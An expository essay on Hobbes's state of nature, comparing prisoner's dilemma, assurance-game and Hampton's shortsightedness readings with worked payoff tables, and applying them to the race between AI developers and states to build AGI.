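# Is war a mistake or a trap? The shortsightedness reading of Hobbes and the AI race

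## Hobbes's state of nature and the games used to describe it

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who lived through his country's civil wars. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people with no common power over them to enforce peace live in a state of war. Philosophers usually call life without such a power the state of nature, and they still disagree about whether people in it would fight because fighting is rational for each of them or because they judge badly. In 1986, the American philosopher Jean Hampton argued that war comes mainly from people misjudging their long-term interest.

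The same question arises about the race to build advanced AI. If the companies and governments involved are making a mistake, information might correct it, but if they are in a trap, someone has to change their incentives or enforce a truce.

### The argument of chapter 13

Hobbes makes his case in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, titled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* in the Standard Ebooks edition. He starts from equality. People differ in strength and wit, he says, but never by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. This shared vulnerability rules out a settled ranking in which the weak keep the peace by deferring to the strong. Equality also gives everyone about the same hope of getting what they want. When two people want something only one can have,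 neither has much reason to give way, and they become enemies.

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house should expect others to come in force to take it and perhaps kill him. Diffidence, an old word for distrust, makes people attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over things as small as a smile or a different opinion.

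Distrust leads to what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means striking first so that the other side cannot. A farmer who wants nothing that his neighbour has still knows that the neighbour could kill him, and he cannot see what the neighbour intends. He could stay on guard, but nobody can watch for plots and alliances day and night, so attacking now looks safer than waiting. The neighbour can work this out too, which gives the farmer a further reason to expect an attack and therefore to launch one, as Piirimäe (2006) explains in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*. Hobbes concludes that no way of securing oneself is "so reasonable" as mastering everyone one can, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat.

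Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would happily live "within modest bounds", but they will not last long if they only defend themselves while the conquerors grow. So the moderate people have to expand as well.

Piirimäe thinks many commentators misread Hobbes when they identify these conquerors with his glory-seekers, and the text seems to support him. Hobbes introduces the conquerors while discussing distrust and says that only some people are like them, whereas he says that every man wants others to value him as highly as he values himself. On Piirimäe's account, resenting an insult is useful because people are more inclined to attack someone they think weak, and a man who lets an insult pass looks weak. If he is right, even fighting for glory is partly calculated.

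Hobbes gives grounds for calling war rational and for calling it irrational. He calls anticipation reasonable, but he also describes his whole argument as an inference from the passions, and in chapter 17 he writes that war follows necessarily from people's natural passions when no visible power keeps them in awe. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, sees a strength in this mixture, because the argument leads to conflict whether a reader thinks people are mainly greedy, mainly timid or mainly proud. Conflict comes sooner in a mixed population, where the timid have more to fear. But because the argument works with any of these motives, chapter 13 alone cannot settle how much of the fighting is error.

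Hobbes uses "war" to mean a known readiness to fight, even when no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. This readiness is enough to ruin farming, building, trade and learning, since nobody can count on keeping what they make. Hobbes describes life in these conditions as "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

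Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in a state of nature. His examples were some of the peoples of America, as he imagined them, and countries in civil war. He also pointed to kings, who have no ruler above them and so stand in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. He thought this case much less miserable than the others, because kings who arm against each other still protect the work of their own subjects.

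### Laws of nature: advice with a condition attached

Hobbes thought that people could get out of the state of nature. Fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline them towards peace, and they can use reason to find terms on which they could agree. He calls these terms the laws of nature, but admits that "laws" is the wrong word, because a law in the proper sense is a command from someone with the right to give it. He says the laws of nature are only "conclusions or theorems" about what keeps people alive, which makes them something like a doctor's advice.

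Hobbes's first law of nature is to seek peace as far as one has any hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second, in chapter 14, is that a person should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up his right to everything and keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. The third is to keep one's covenants, meaning agreements in which at least one side delivers later and the other has to trust it.

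The clause about others matters because someone who disarms among armed neighbours makes himself their prey, and Hobbes says that nobody is bound to do that. He generalises this in chapter 15. The laws of nature always bind *in foro interno*, in a person's own conscience, so everyone must sincerely want them to take effect. But they do "not always" bind outward action, because a man who keeps all his promises where nobody else does will only ruin himself. A man who has good security that others will keep the peace, and who breaks it anyway, is seeking war.

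So under the same advice, people should keep the peace when others are peaceful and arm themselves when others are armed. The advice does not explain how to get from arms to peace, which requires somebody to move first. Hobbes argues that if two people in the state of nature agree that each will do something later, any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement, because the one who performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. He thinks words are too weak to hold back ambition, greed and anger. Once a common power can compel both sides, the suspicion is no longer reasonable and the agreement binds.

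### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Since the later twentieth century, many readers have put Hobbes's argument in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the two games that matter most here, two players, A and B, choose separately whether to cooperate (keep the peace) or defect (attack). A's result comes first and B's second. The numbers are Piirimäe's, and they only rank the outcomes from best (4) to worst (1).

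In a prisoner's dilemma the best result is to defect while the other side cooperates:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection *dominates*. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would have got by cooperating. Promising to cooperate does not help, because each of them still does better by breaking the promise.

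In an assurance game the best result is mutual cooperation:

| Assurance game | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A now gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. If B defects, A still gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Neither choice dominates, so A does best by matching what A expects B to do. Mutual peace and mutual war are both stable, because neither side gains by switching on its own. Two players who both want peace can therefore end up at war if each expects the other to attack.

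The only difference between the tables is that the 3 and the 4 are swapped. Their order shows whether a person would rather attack a peaceful neighbour or live in peace with him. In chapter 15, Hobbes imagines a fool who claims that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it pays. Hobbes replies that nobody survives a general war without allies, and that people will not knowingly accept a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him. Such a man can survive only through other people's errors, which he cannot count on. Piirimäe concludes that the fool has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, while Hobbes's rational man has those of an assurance game. But Hobbes's reply covers only cases where the other side has already performed or some power will make it perform, and he never says that it is rational to perform first.

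A small change in the players' motives also turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Piirimäe supposes that each player cares about coming out ahead as well as about his own payoff. If the numbers in the assurance game are treated as amounts, and a player gives half his weight to his own payoff and half to the gap between his payoff and the other's, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to him (half of 4, with no gap). Lone defection is worth 2.5 (half of 3, plus half of the gap of 2), so he now prefers to attack a peaceful neighbour. With these payoffs, the switch happens as soon as the gap gets more than a third of the weight. Piirimäe grants that the numbers are conjectural, and *Leviathan* doesn't specify exactly how much a man values superiority. Still, the example shows how glory could turn one game into the other.

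### Repetition and the discount factor

The games described so far are played once. In a repeated game, the same players meet again and again, which can change what it is rational to do. A player can reward or punish what the other did earlier, and so give the other a reason to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma has been played this way from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, its inventors had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950.

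Suppose that B will cooperate until A defects, and will then defect in every later round. Suppose also that the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma are amounts, and that nobody knows which round will be the last. If A defects today, A gets 4 instead of 3, but in every later round both get 2 instead of 3. Whether defecting benefits A overall depends on how much those later rounds count.

The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. With a factor of 0.9, the loss in the next round counts as 0.9 and the loss in the round after that as 0.81. Together these already outweigh the gain of 1, so A should cooperate. With the same payoffs but a factor of 0.2, the losses count as 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on. They never add up to more than 0.25, however long the game lasts, so A should defect.

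A player's discount factor may be low because he is impatient or fails to think ahead, or because there is a real chance that no next round will come. In the latter case, discounting the next round heavily is not a mistake. Hoekstra argues that this kind of cooperation grows out of early dealings in which little is at stake, whereas in Hobbes's state of nature the early dealings may well be a matter of killing or being killed. The same two people may also never meet again. If that is likely enough, or if one of them suspects that the other thinks so, it becomes rational to treat the game as though it happened only once. Hampton's explanation requires a man who attacks his neighbour to be shortsighted, but the attack alone doesn't show whether he was shortsighted or had correctly judged that there was no future to protect.

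### The AI race and Hobbes's puzzle

An AI race, as meant here, occurs when developers or states speed up their AI work, sacrificing some safety, mainly to reach a goal before their rivals. The goal people usually have in mind is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. The companies in the race include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The main states are the United States and China. By this definition, a company that would work just as fast without rivals is not racing. In the two tables, cooperating means keeping to a safer pace and defecting means speeding up.

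Two American companies share a government that could set a pace for both and punish either for exceeding it. The United States and China have no government above them, so they are much closer to Hobbes's gladiators. An American company and a Chinese one have no common government either.

Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign, a person or assembly with enough power to make everyone keep their agreements. His readers have never quite settled how people whose reason leads them into war could use reason to get out of it. Setting up a sovereign takes an agreement, and in a prisoner's dilemma each person does better by breaking agreements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, if the state of nature is anything like as bad as Hobbes makes it, people could never make such a pact or put it into practice. In the assurance game, everyone likes peace best. If they all know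 this, they might reach peace by themselves, and then, as Piirimäe observes, the case for an absolute sovereign fails. Hobbes therefore needs people who are reasonable enough to create a government but cannot live in peace without one.

Hobbes seems to have partly conceded the point. Near the end of *Leviathan* he remarks that hardly any state had beginnings that one could justify in good conscience, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes to mean that rulers have generally imposed government by force and fraud. Conquest does avoid the puzzle, but in a way that is hard to justify. An AI treaty between rival powers would have to come about by agreement, and the governments would have to negotiate it while they still had every reason to distrust each other.

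## The view that rational agents are trapped

On the rationality account of Hobbes, war in the state of nature does not require anyone to make a mistake. Self-interested reasoning will lead each person to attack even if he sees the dangers clearly, predicts his neighbours correctly and cares about his distant future. The philosophers who read Hobbes this way mostly rest their case on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other side does.

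### Rawls and Gauthier on the single game

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called Hobbes's state of nature the "classical example" of the prisoner's dilemma. He was interested in cases where people decide separately, and each decides sensibly given what the others are doing, but all end up worse off than they had to be. The philosopher David Gauthier had already taken a similar view in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), which Eggers, in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, calls a pioneering study.

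Gauthier compared the state of nature to the problem of international disarmament. Suppose two rival powers would both be better off if neither had weapons than if both did, but each would do best by keeping its weapons while the other disarmed, and worst by disarming alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both stay armed, and better information would not help them. A power that learns its rival is peaceful would have a reason to disarm in an assurance game, but here it learns only that it can keep its weapons, or use them, at little risk.

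Hobbes's three causes of quarrel all give a sensible person reason to attack a peaceful neighbour rather than live beside him. In *Unravelling into war*, Schaefer and Sohn (2021) reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of Hobbes, but they point to a passage that supports it. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people seek power to secure their long-term well-being, and that one person gains power at another's expense. If so, the more someone cares about his future, the more reason he has to subdue his neighbours, which makes it harder to explain war by shortsightedness.

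The prisoner's dilemma also shows what a sovereign is for. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table are amounts, and a sovereign imposes a penalty of 2 for every attack. Attacking a peaceful neighbour now yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for mutual peace. Attacking an aggressive one yields 0 instead of 2, which is less than the 1 for keeping the peace. Peace is now the better choice in both cases, and the sovereign has not had to correct anyone's beliefs.

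Writers on international relations have applied the argument to states. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* presents it as one of the first structural accounts of human relations, meaning that it does not depend on anyone's character.

### Kavka and the last round

The weakness of the single game is that neighbours usually meet again. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka therefore modelled the state of nature as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, first in a 1983 article and then in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986). Schaefer and Sohn think the repeated game is more realistic because it gives people a reason to care about their reputations.

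Repetition does not always sustain cooperation, though. If both players know which round will be the last, a line of reasoning called backward induction leads them to defect from the start.

Suppose that A and B will play exactly ten rounds. In round 10 there are no later rounds to influence, so they play as they would in a single game, and both defect. A would cooperate in round 9 only if doing so made B more likely to cooperate in round 10, but A knows that B will defect in round 10 whatever happens. The same is true for B, so both defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player gets 2 a round, for a total of 20, whereas each would have got 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

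With a thousand rounds, the argument takes more steps but reaches the same conclusion. As Schaefer and Sohn put it, the finitely repeated game becomes almost indistinguishable from the single-round game.

The argument depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the players know when the game ends. People in a state of nature rarely know which meeting will be their last, and Hampton's explanation of war assumes a game with no known end. The second is that the players' rationality is common knowledge, which means that both are rational, both know this, both know that the other knows it, and so on. If A suspects that B might reward cooperation, A may do well to cooperate for a while to find out.

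Still, backward induction shows that looking ahead is not enough to produce peace. A player who reasons back from round 10 defects in round 1, while one who never thought about round 10 might cooperate. The same would apply to an AI race if it had a known last round, but people disagree about whether it does.

### Four assumptions behind racing

The usual argument for racing to build advanced AI has the form of the single game. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but first reconstructs the case for it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and is at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A state that races to AGI, in the paper's sense, avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals' developers. The paper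 finds four assumptions behind this policy.

Advocates have to believe that AGI is feasible soon, since there is little point in racing towards something a century away. Several heads of AI companies have said that it is. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026". Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". All three run companies that sell AI, so they have an interest in promoting this view.

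Advocates also believe that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They reason that AGI could do most or all human work, and that large numbers of such systems working together would speed up economic growth and technological progress. The side that pulled ahead in both would then pull ahead militarily. If AI also sped up AI research, a small lead could grow very quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a similar claim by Vladimir Putin as an example of zero-sum thinking: "whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world".

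American government documents tend to claim less than this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a race for "global dominance". But according to the summary on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and security benefits". A country could do both without being able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there "is no GDP race". They would not count a contest for such benefits as a race to AGI, because it has no finish line and the losers could catch up.

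The next assumption is that it matters a great deal who wins. Altman and Amodei have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Aschenbrenner thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. People can accept this assumption without thinking well of American power. Any government would regard a hostile state with a decisive strategic advantage as a grave threat, so the Chinese government could make the same argument about the United States.

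Finally, advocates assume that somebody else is racing, or soon will be. In 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go, a defeat that Chinese commentators describe as a "Sputnik moment", according to the commission. Two months later China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commission also cites an estimate that state-led investment in China's semiconductor industry had passed $150 billion in the decade from 2014. These are signs of a serious effort to lead in AI, though a country could make such an effort without trying to be first to AGI.

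Because of its view of the competition, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The program would have multiyear contracts and national priority for the supplies it needs. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. The Action Plan likewise calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, in a passage that Asia Times quotes.

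Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma between two agents. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 4, because it gains the decisive advantage, and the other gets 0, because the racer then dominates it. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. The payoffs are in the same order as in the earlier table, so both sides race.

Many advocates accept that AGI could be dangerous, so they need a reason to think that speed will not make the danger much worse. One common argument is that researchers can learn to align powerful AI systems, or get them to act as their users or designers intend, only by working on powerful systems. Slowing down AI would then slow down alignment research as well and gain little. Delay would also postpone the cures for diseases and faster economic growth that AGI might bring. Critics dispute all four assumptions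 and these supporting arguments, but anyone who accepts them will not see racing as a mistake.

### Rivalry as a formula

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a formal version of the trap. They suppose that each of two competing economies values its own AI capability and dislikes its rival's. Each one's security is then

own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where ψ, the rivalry coefficient, is a number above zero that measures how much the rival's progress hurts.

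Suppose that ψ is 1, that sides A and B each have a capability of 10, and that racing would raise this to 12. If both hold back, each scores 10 − 10 = 0. If A races alone, A scores 2 and B scores −2. If both race, each scores 12 − 12 = 0. Racing adds 2 to a side's score whatever its rival does, so both race. Catalini and colleagues assume that work on alignment slows the growth of capability, and conclude that both sides will cut alignment to the lowest level they can get away with, which is below the level that would be best for the world.

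In this example, however, both sides score 0 whether they race or hold back, so the formula alone doesn't show that racing has harmed them. (Both would lose by racing together if ψ were above 1, and gain if it were below 1.) The harm has to come from the danger of misaligned AI, which the formula omits. The reason Catalini and colleagues give for putting capability first is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, whereas misalignment is a future one. But a government that gives a danger no weight because it lies in the future may be shortsighted, in which case the race is partly a mistake. A convincing case for the trap has to count the danger in full and show that each side still does better by racing.

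### When racing pays despite the danger

Suppose that racing adds 0.3 to a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1, and adds 0.05 to the chance of a catastrophe that would do the developer harm of size C. The prize is the whole difference between winning and losing, so it includes whatever the developer fears from a rival's victory. The expected gain from racing is 0.3 × 1 and the expected loss is 0.05 × C. The expected gain is larger whenever C is below 6, so a developer can have good reason to race even if it knows all these numbers exactly and believes nothing false.

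Suppose that a hundred parties, including the developer, would each lose C in the catastrophe. The total expected loss is 100 × 0.05 × C, or 5C. If only the developer enjoys the prize, the gain is still 0.3, so racing does more harm than good once C is above 0.06. Racing is still sensible for the developer as long as C is below 6. If C is 2, for instance, the developer expects to gain 0.2, while the hundred parties together expect a net loss of 9.7.

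The result depends on who gets the prize. If winning brought cures and growth worth 1 to each of the hundred parties, the total gain would be 30 and the collective threshold would rise to 6, the same as the private one. If the developer's chance of winning rose only by as much as a rival's fell, the group would gain nothing, and any added danger would make racing bad for the group.

The case of a prize taken from a rival turns the sum into a prisoner's dilemma. Let there be two developers, A and B, and let C be 2. Whatever chance of the prize one gains by racing alone, the other loses, and if both race these changes cancel out. Each racer adds 0.05 to the chance of a catastrophe that hits both. Compared with neither racing, the results are:

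| C = 2 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −0.4, 0.2 |
| A races | 0.2, −0.4 | −0.2, −0.2 |

If B holds back, A gets 0.2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A loses 0.2 by racing and 0.4 by holding back. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each loses 0.2, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Telling them about the danger would not change their choices, because they have already taken it into account.

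If C is 10 instead, racing alone brings a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.5, leaving the racer 0.2 worse off. If the other side is already racing, joining in means a loss of 1.0, against 0.8 for staying out. So a developer who races is making a mistake by its own standards, whatever its rival does. The numbers are invented, but they show that a real danger, even one the racer shares, makes racing irrational only if it is large compared with the prize. Someone who thinks losing to a rival would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe will put C close to 1, and will race.

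The same gap between private gain and shared loss can arise among companies with no geopolitical rivalry. Catalini and colleagues consider firms that deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and must decide how much to spend on checking the agents' work. The decision depends on how much of any resulting harm the firm has to pay for, whether through the courts, insurance or its reputation. When the firm pays for almost none of it, spending on checks falls towards the minimum, even if the firm understands the risk. This result is theoretical, but it suggests a remedy like Hobbes's, in which someone with the power to enforce payment can make caution serve the firm's own interest.

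### The people the dilemma leaves out

The single-play version fits Hobbes's text poorly. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live in peace with him, but Hobbes's moderate people have no such preference. Schaefer and Sohn add that the dilemma gives fear no role. If attacking is better whatever the neighbour intends, a man has no need to wonder about those intentions, yet Hobbes's people worry about them constantly. Kavka's repeated version has the same problem, because in each round taken alone both players would still rather attack.

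A defender of the rationality account can reply that one conqueror is enough to cause a war. A moderate man who knows he faces a conqueror does better to fight than to be conquered, so the two will be at war without either making an error. But this does not explain why two moderate people would fight each other.

Advocates of racing to AGI may also overlook the moderates. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whether or not the rival races. Yet advocates treat China's efforts as essential to their case, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there would be no urgent need to race if no one else were planning to build AGI quickly. A government that races only because it thinks its rival is racing, and would prefer that both held back, has the preferences of Hobbes's moderate man.

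## Hampton's view: war comes from misjudging long-term interest

The rationality account doesn't explain why two moderate people would fight each other. Jean Hampton's explanation, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), is that many people undervalue what they would gain from years of cooperation, and that the others know this and arm themselves. She wanted an account that explained why war was likely but still left people able to reason their way out of it, and she thought neither existing account did both.

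### Why Hampton rejected the other accounts

Hampton believes that Hobbes changed his mind about what causes war. In his early *Elements of Law*, vanity leads people to compare themselves with others, then to distrust them, and finally to attack them. In the later *Leviathan*, the main causes are competition and distrust, according to *La interpretación de Jean Hampton del conflicto en el estado de naturaleza* (Plata Pineda, 2016). Hampton thinks this change strengthened Hobbes's argument but did not make it succeed.

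Hampton mainly objects that the rationality account leaves the laws of nature with no role. They require a man to keep the peace if others do, but in a single prisoner's dilemma his best choice does not depend on what others do. She also asks how reason could get people out of the war if it got them into it.

Hobbes replied to the Foole (his spelling of "fool") that a cheat loses the allies he needs. This points to a different game, a repeated one, and Hampton fills in the reasoning. People in the state of nature are likely to deal with each other often, without knowing which deal will be their last. A man who keeps an agreement benefits from that bargain and also shows his partner that he will keep later ones, so both can continue to profit. The Foole counts what cheating brings him today and overlooks what it loses him in later rounds.

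If this reply is sound, however, sensible people who play the game repeatedly have good reason to live in peace. They could keep their agreements without a sovereign, and Hobbes's case for government would fail. The rationality account therefore has trouble with both versions of the game, since the laws of nature are useless to people who play only once.

Hampton considers two ways to save this account. One is to suppose that some people are mad or irrational, which would give everyone else a reason to strike first. She grants that this would produce enough fighting, but it does not explain how the people who started the war could later accept the laws of nature. The other, from Kavka, is to suppose that people know which round of their interactions will be the last. Hampton replies that even in our own society nobody knows how many more times they will be able to cooperate with someone.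 People in the state of nature could hardly find this out, let alone make it common knowledge.

The second reply is weaker than it looks. Schaefer and Sohn point out that backward induction requires players to know only that the game cannot go on beyond some limit, not exactly when it will end. Everyone knows that people die, so this condition is met. But the argument still needs common knowledge of rationality, which is a demanding assumption to make about two frightened neighbours.

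The passions account attributes war to glory. Hampton objects, as Piirimäe reports it, that glory could cause a general war only if it dominated an implausibly large number of people. This would not fit Hobbes's psychology, in which people mostly want to stay alive. It would also undermine his remedy, since advice on how to survive is of little use to people who care more about their reputation than their lives. If only a few people were like this, the others could make defensive alliances and trade among themselves. The state of nature would then look more like the fairly peaceful one described by John Locke, a later English philosopher.

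### Two kinds of shortsightedness

In her own proposal, Hampton keeps the repeated prisoner's dilemma but suggests that "many people fail to appreciate the long-term benefits of cooperation" and take the short-term gain instead. The rest are "legitimately fearful" that their partners are shortsighted, and doubt that they could change this by cooperating first. So even farsighted people play as though there were only one round, and because their fear is legitimate, they are not making a mistake.

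The account also explains why the laws of nature are conditional. Cooperation benefits each side if the other is likely to cooperate, so Hobbes's advice is correct even when hardly anyone is in a position to act on it.

Hampton describes two kinds of shortsightedness. *Critical Notice*, Zenzinger's review of Hampton's book, calls them cognitive and affective. The cognitively shortsighted either never notice that they will meet the same people again or cannot work out what those meetings are worth. The affectively shortsighted realise they may meet again but think the prospect too remote to matter. Hampton considers the affective kind more important.

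There is some reason to think the cognitive kind of shortsightedness is rare. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) used computer simulations of simple agents to study how natural selection would shape decisions about whether to cooperate. An agent that mistakes a single meeting for the first of many risks being cheated once, whereas one that makes the opposite mistake can lose a long series of profitable exchanges. Because the second mistake was far more harmful to the agent, selection favoured agents that cooperated even when the signs pointed to a single meeting. If human minds evolved in this way, people should tend to expect too many future dealings rather than too few. But the result depends on being cheated once doing relatively little harm. In Hobbes's state of nature, a man who is cheated may lose his life, so it could be safer to err on the side of suspicion.

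The affective kind raises a different difficulty, because "too remote" can mean several things. Suppose a farmer could trade seed with his neighbour for the next twenty harvests, but steals the neighbour's store instead. He may wrongly believe that they will probably never deal again, a mistake that better information could correct. He may believe, correctly, that one of them is likely to be dead by spring, in which case he has judged well. Or he may fully expect the twenty harvests and just not care much about them.

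It is hard to say what mistake the last of these farmers has made. Economists usually treat a low discount factor as a preference, and by that standard he has chosen well. Hobbes would have judged him by whether his choice helped keep him alive. If the farmer wants a long life but starts a feud over this year's seed, he has failed by his own standard. One test is whether he would do the same again if he clearly saw all the consequences. If he would, he has not misjudged anything, though what he wants makes him impossible to live with.

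Hampton can explain war without settling this, since all three farmers steal the seed. But the answer matters for the claim that war is a mistake, because she writes that people may believe "either rightly or wrongly" that they are playing a single round, and someone who is right about this has made no mistake.

### The evidence in Hobbes

The best evidence for Hampton's reading comes from *De Cive*, which Hobbes published in Latin nine years before *Leviathan*. He writes that an "irrational appetite" makes people "greedily prefer the present good" to the future, even though that good brings unforeseen evils. He also says that most men acknowledge the laws of nature but are unfit to observe them because they want present profit.

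These remarks fit both kinds of shortsightedness. People who do not foresee the evils have failed to think ahead. Those who acknowledge the laws and break them anyway know what would be good for them in the long run but give it too little weight. Hobbes calls the appetite irrational, so he at least did not regard preferring the present as merely a matter of taste.

Hobbes makes a similar point at the end of chapter 18 of *Leviathan*. He says that nature has given all men "notable multiplying glasses", or magnifying lenses, which make every small payment look like a great grievance. These lenses are their passions and self-love. Men lack "prospective glasses", or telescopes, which would show them the distant miseries that the payments prevent. The telescopes are moral and civil science, which people can learn.

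But the people in chapter 18 are taxpayers who resent paying for a government they already have, which is not the same as attacking a neighbour in the state of nature. Hobbes does say that all men are shortsighted in this way, so it is fair to suppose that they would also be shortsighted without a government. He does not, however, use this defect to explain the war in chapter 13.

Hampton gives glory a smaller role. It leads people to overrate their strength and hence their chance of winning a fight. If B is vain in this way, A may expect B to attack even though B would probably lose, and may decide to attack first. In Hampton's view, glory "feeds the fear" that one's partner is shortsighted, so even a little vanity can cause a lot of distrust. Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected that people could want glory only once they lived in society. Hampton replies that people also wish to prevail over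 animals and even inanimate things, so they could have this wish before there was any society.

### How a few shortsighted people spoil cooperation

Simple arithmetic shows how far the fear of shortsighted partners can reach. Take the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and let two players, A and B, choose between two policies for the whole repeated game. To trust is to cooperate until the partner defects and to defect ever after. To attack is to defect in every round. With a discount factor of 0.6, the total values are:

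| Discount factor 0.6 | B trusts | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A trusts | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| A attacks | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

If both trust, for example, each gets 3 in every round. With each round weighted at 0.6 times the one before, that adds up to 7.5 (3 + 1.8 + 1.08 and so on). If A attacks a trusting partner, A gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, which adds up to 7 with the same weighting.

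The payoffs in the table are ordered as in an assurance game. Schaefer and Sohn credit the philosopher Brian Skyrms with showing that a prisoner's dilemma essentially becomes an assurance game when it is repeated without end. But for a player with a discount factor of 0.2, mutual trust is worth 3.75, while attacking a trusting partner is worth 4.5. Mutual attack is worth 2.5 and trusting an attacker 1.5, so he is still in a prisoner's dilemma. These numbers illustrate Hampton's idea. Of two neighbours who face the same harvests and dangers, the farsighted one would rather live in peace, while the shortsighted one would rather attack.

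Now suppose the farsighted player does not know whether his partner will trust or attack. If the partner trusts, he gains 0.5 by trusting rather than attacking (7.5 instead of 7). If the partner attacks, he loses 1 by trusting (4 instead of 5). Let q be the share of people who always attack. Trusting is at least as good as attacking if 0.5 × (1 − q) ≥ q, that is, if no more than a third of people always attack.

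The same calculation works for any discount factor d and any payoff S to someone who cooperates while his partner defects. Trusting pays if

(1 − q)(2d − 1)/(1 − d) ≥ q(2 − S).

The left side is the expected gain from meeting a partner who trusts. The right side is the expected loss from meeting one who attacks, and it covers only the first round, because after that both players defect whichever policy the farsighted player chose. In the earlier table S was 1, a mild disappointment. If the lone cooperator loses his farm or is badly wounded, S might be −10. The largest share of attackers that trust can survive is then much smaller:

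| | S = 1 | S = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.6 | 33% | 4% |
| d = 0.9 | 89% | 40% |

If the discount factor d is 0.6 and S is −10, every farsighted person will also attack when more than one person in twenty-five is an attacker. If d is below 0.5, trusting is not worthwhile even when there are no attackers.

The effect can also spread through a population in stages. Suppose S is −10, 10% of people are so shortsighted that they always attack, 35% have a discount factor of 0.6, and 55% have one of 0.9. The middle group can tolerate only 4% of attackers, so they start to attack. Now 45% of people attack, which is more than the most farsighted group can tolerate, so they attack too. Everyone ends up at war, though only the first 10% were too shortsighted to cooperate with a trustworthy partner.

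These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out policies that might do better, such as starting with small trades or watching how a neighbour treats others. But it does support Hampton's claim that shortsightedness need not be universal to cause a general war. How many shortsighted people it takes depends heavily on how harmful misplaced trust is. When S falls from 1 to −10, it takes far fewer, and people who have judged their situation correctly then do most of the fighting.

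### Who would set up the sovereign?

Hampton saw that her account made Hobbes's remedy harder to explain. At the start of her sixth chapter, *Hobbes's social contract*, she asks how people who can keep virtually no contracts could keep one that creates a sovereign. She answers that choosing a ruler is not a prisoner's dilemma, even for people who face one whenever they trade.

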